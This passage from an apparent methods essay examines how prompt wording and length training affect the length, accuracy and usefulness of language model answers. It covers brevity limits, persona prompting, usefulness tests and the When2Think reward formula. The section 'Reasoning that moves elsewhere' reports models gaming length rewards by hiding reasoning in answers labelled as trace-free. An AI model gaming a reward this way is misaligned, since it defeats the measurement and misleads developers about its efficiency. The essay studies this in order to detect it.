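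This suggests that much of the longer text was harmful, but the gain is probably inflated. Almost any change to a prompt changes some answers, and because Hakim picked these problems for the large models' poor results on them, most of those changes will be improvements. A reworded prompt of normal length would have shown how much of the gain came from brevity. The experiment also does not show whether the same limit would lower accuracy on the other 1,370 problems. Hakim also notes that the large models were partly chosen for their tendency to overthink, so the narrowing of the gap between large and small models is an upper bound.

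The benefit also varied with the task. On a reading test called BoolQ, the brevity limit did not narrow the gap. Hakim argues that longer responses are necessary there because a reader has to combine several sentences of a passage.

Shorter responses can also come from refusals, which are brief and useless. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) tested for this in models that handle both images and text by splitting the difference in average length into three parts. Shorter answers, when the model did answer, accounted for 98–100% of the difference, and the change in refusal rate accounted for at most 1.8%. The same calculation works for the two prompts of a pair.

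#### Depth against clarity

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, show how longer answers can become better and worse at once. They gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions, with and without a prompt telling it to act as an expert such as a cardiologist or an economist. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. These are three of the scores for the plain questions and for the best method of choosing an expert role:

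| | No role | Expert role |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.55 |
| Average of all six qualities | 4.39 | 4.38 |

The average almost completely hides the trade-off. Answers in an expert role were also longer, with more caveats and specialist terms, partly because the role prompts encouraged professional terminology. No human readers checked the scores. The roles described the model, not the user, so the result is only indirect evidence about ornate questions.

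Readers' preference for a longer answer can depend on how much time they have. During Li and colleagues' timed exams, the 13 participants found the assistant's adapted answers slightly harder to understand than its standard ones (3.46 against 3.61 out of 5). Four of the novices later compared pairs of answers without a time limit and chose the adapted answer as more helpful 79% of the time. The percentages imply only about 14 comparisons, but the contrast with the exam ratings shows why a usefulness test should give readers a realistic amount of time.

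#### Measuring usefulness

One way to find out whether extra text is useful is to remove it and see how readers manage:

1. Mark the content that appears in the ornate response but not in the plain one.
2. Make a second copy of the ornate response without that content.
3. Give each reader one copy at random, followed by a task that the answer should help with.
4. Record how well the reader does and how long the reading takes.

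Suppose readers of the 300-word original get 80% of the follow-up questions right after three minutes, and readers of a 60-word copy get 79% right after one. These readers learned very little from the other 240 words, which took two minutes to read. If the second group gets only 60% right, the extra text was useful and the shorter copy should have included it.

Rare but serious problems need a different method. If a warning matters to one reader in 500, a test with 100 readers will probably not detect its value. Specialists can instead list the necessary warnings before they see any responses, and the tester can check whether each response contains them. The write-up should report size, accuracy, clarity and missing warnings separately, because a single average can hide the kind of trade-off that Xiao and colleagues found.

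### The right length with the wrong content

Two responses to the counting problem can be almost equally long and very different to read:

> The two-element subsets of S number C(n, 2) for n = 5, so 10.

> There are 5 × 4 = 20 ordered picks, and half of that is 10.

The two responses are each about 60 characters long, but the first contains unexplained notation, and a reader who doesn't know C(n, 2) learns only the answer. If a model gave the first response to the ornate prompt and the second to the plain one, its wording ratio would be about 1, though the machinery rubric would detect the added notation. To find out whether the notation matters, a tester can ask readers to solve the same problem for 6 people. Those who understood the method will get 15.

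Length is also a poor guide to how many steps a response contains. On the 115 problems in Hakim's study, the large models wrote 59% more tokens than the small ones but slightly fewer explicit steps (9.1 versus 10.5).

A long trace that contributes little to the answer is harder to detect, because trace length is only a rough sign of effort. Cutting a trace short shows when the answer first becomes available, but paired prompts allow another test. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token trace for a plainly worded problem and a 2,000-token trace for an ornate version of it. The tester can place the shorter trace after the ornate prompt and have the model answer from there. If accuracy over many problems stays the same, the model didn't need the extra 1,000 tokens, but if it falls, some of them probably helped the model interpret the ornate wording.

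This test needs a trace that the tester can read and edit, and problems on which the model's first answer is sometimes wrong. When the first answer is correct, checking it doesn't change the result, so the check looks like waste, even though the same habit may correct a wrong answer on another problem.

### Tasks without an agreed minimum

Most tasks graded by difficulty have an answer that a program can check. Much of what people ask for, such as advice, explanations, a garden plan or a database design, has no such answer. Nobody can state the shortest sufficient answer to "Should I change careers?", so scores that measure how far a response exceeds that minimum don't apply.

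The second condition still does, because comparing two wordings requires no minimum. For example:

| | Plain | Ornate |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | My landlord hasn't fixed the heating for two weeks. What can I do? | What recourse do I have against a landlord who has failed to remedy a heating defect for two weeks? |
| Harder | My landlord hasn't fixed the heating for two weeks, and I've stopped paying rent. What can I do? | What recourse do I have against a landlord who has failed to remedy a heating defect for two weeks, given that I have withheld rent? |

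The harder version adds unpaid rent, which creates a new legal problem. A tester can't say how long the answer should be, but it should address that problem. The answers to the ornate and plain versions should make mostly the same points.

To compare how much a plain response and an ornate one cover, the tester can ask several housing lawyers to independently list the points a good answer needs. The tester keeps the points most of them list, then counts how many each response covers and how many words it uses per point. If both responses cover six points and the ornate one uses twice as many words, the difference is mostly style or padding. If the ornate response covers nine points and the plain one six, the plain response may be incomplete. The harder prompts are also slightly longer because they include an extra fact, so the tester needs a control prompt with an added fact that doesn't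 change the advice.

Experts will disagree about some points, which is useful because their answers then give a range of acceptable lengths instead of a minimum. If three lawyers write answers of 80, 120 and 200 words that other lawyers all accept, a 150-word response is unremarkable, but a 900-word response needs an explanation. A few dozen such questions would be enough to show whether a model's responses usually fall outside the range.

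The tester should analyse different kinds of open-ended question separately. In Xiao and colleagues' study, the expert role slightly raised the average score on requests for advice, from 4.38 to 4.40, but lowered it from 4.44 to 4.32 on requests to explain a concept. Caveats and structured recommendations may be useful enough to justify a longer answer when someone describes chest pain, but may only distract when someone asks how interest rates affect inflation. A language model assigned these scores, and Xiao and colleagues warn that such judges may give higher scores to answers that are longer or use professional terms. Before relying on a judge, a tester can give it pairs of answers that make identical points, one padded and one not, and compare the scores.

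### Models trained to the measurement

Developers now train models to adjust the length of their reasoning. If the training rewards short reasoning on easy problems and the test measures whether the model keeps its reasoning short on similar problems, a good result shows that the training worked, but not that the model can judge the difficulty of an unfamiliar problem.

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, give a clear example of such training. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A reference model first attempted each problem several times, which gave its success rate and average token count. During training, a correct response with a reasoning trace then earned a bonus:

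bonus = δ × exp(−α × T ÷ τ)

Here δ (delta) is the largest possible bonus, T is the number of tokens in the response, τ (tau) is the reference model's average token count for that problem, and α (alpha) is 0.9 times the reference model's success rate. If the reference model always solves a problem, α is 0.9, and halving the response from the average length raises the bonus from 0.41δ to 0.64δ. If it succeeds one time in ten, α is 0.09, and the same cut raises the bonus only from 0.91δ to 0.96δ. The model therefore has a strong incentive to be brief on easy problems and almost none on hard ones.

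The training had the intended effect on a 500-problem sample of MATH. At the easiest level, average output fell from 1,199 tokens to 619, and accuracy was 95.8%. About 20% of responses included a reasoning trace at the easiest level, compared with over 70% at the hardest. On AIME 2024, output fell by 28%, and the share of problems the model solved at least once in three attempts rose from 46% to 56%.

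These are real improvements in efficiency, and the higher accuracy on AIME shows that they didn't come just from stopping too early. But the training problems and most of the test problems come from competition mathematics, where wording correlates with difficulty, so the model may have learned to recognise the style of a hard competition problem. Shim and colleagues did not test easy problems written in that style, and they leave open-ended tasks to future work.

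#### Reasoning that moves elsewhere

A length target can also push reasoning into text that the target doesn't cover. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes this problem in hybrid models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Some training methods give a higher reward for a correct answer without a trace and identify such answers by their first token. One model trained this way, AutoThink, began its response as if answering directly and then reasoned at length.

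When2Think's formula contains a similar incentive, because a correct response without a trace earns the full bonus δ, however long it is. Shim and colleagues report all generated tokens, so their totals include any reasoning in the visible answer. A count of the trace alone would miss that reasoning. For example, in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens on AIME 2024 problems with thinking switched off.

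Some developers limit the length of answers given without a reasoning trace, to keep models from moving their reasoning into the answer. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) reports that when one method had no such limit, its answers without a trace were nearly as long as those with one. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) altered the internal workings of hybrid models and concluded that much of their improvement without a trace comes from reasoning that has moved into the answer. Higher accuracy without a trace is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to solve problems with less work.

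#### Tests that training is unlikely to have covered

A model that judges difficulty should do so when the usual cues are missing or point the wrong way. Several tests can check this:

- **Reversed wording.** Easy problems appear in the style of a competition and hard ones in the style of a chat message. A model that has learned to associate competition style with long reasoning will write too much on the first and too little on the second.
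- **A small change that removes the difficulty.** "What is the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13?" takes several steps, and the answer is 9. With 49 in place of 13, the answer is 0, because 49 is 7 × 7. The two prompts look almost identical, so a difference in length must come from the mathematics.
- **Difficulty from another source.** The model solves tasks from outside mathematics, such as finding a contradiction between two witness statements, with difficulty levels that people have set in advance.
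- **New problems.** The tester writes half the problems after the model's release and keeps them private. If response length fits difficulty well on the public half and poorly on the private half, the model has probably learned the public problems or their style.

Each test should count the trace and the visible answer both separately and together, so that moving reasoning from one to the other can't improve the score. If the developer has released the version of the model from before the length training, the tester should run it too. Suppose training cuts the average response to easy problems from 1,200 tokens to 600, but the wording ratio on them stays at 1.8. The model now writes less on easy problems, but scholarly wording still lengthens its responses by the same factor.
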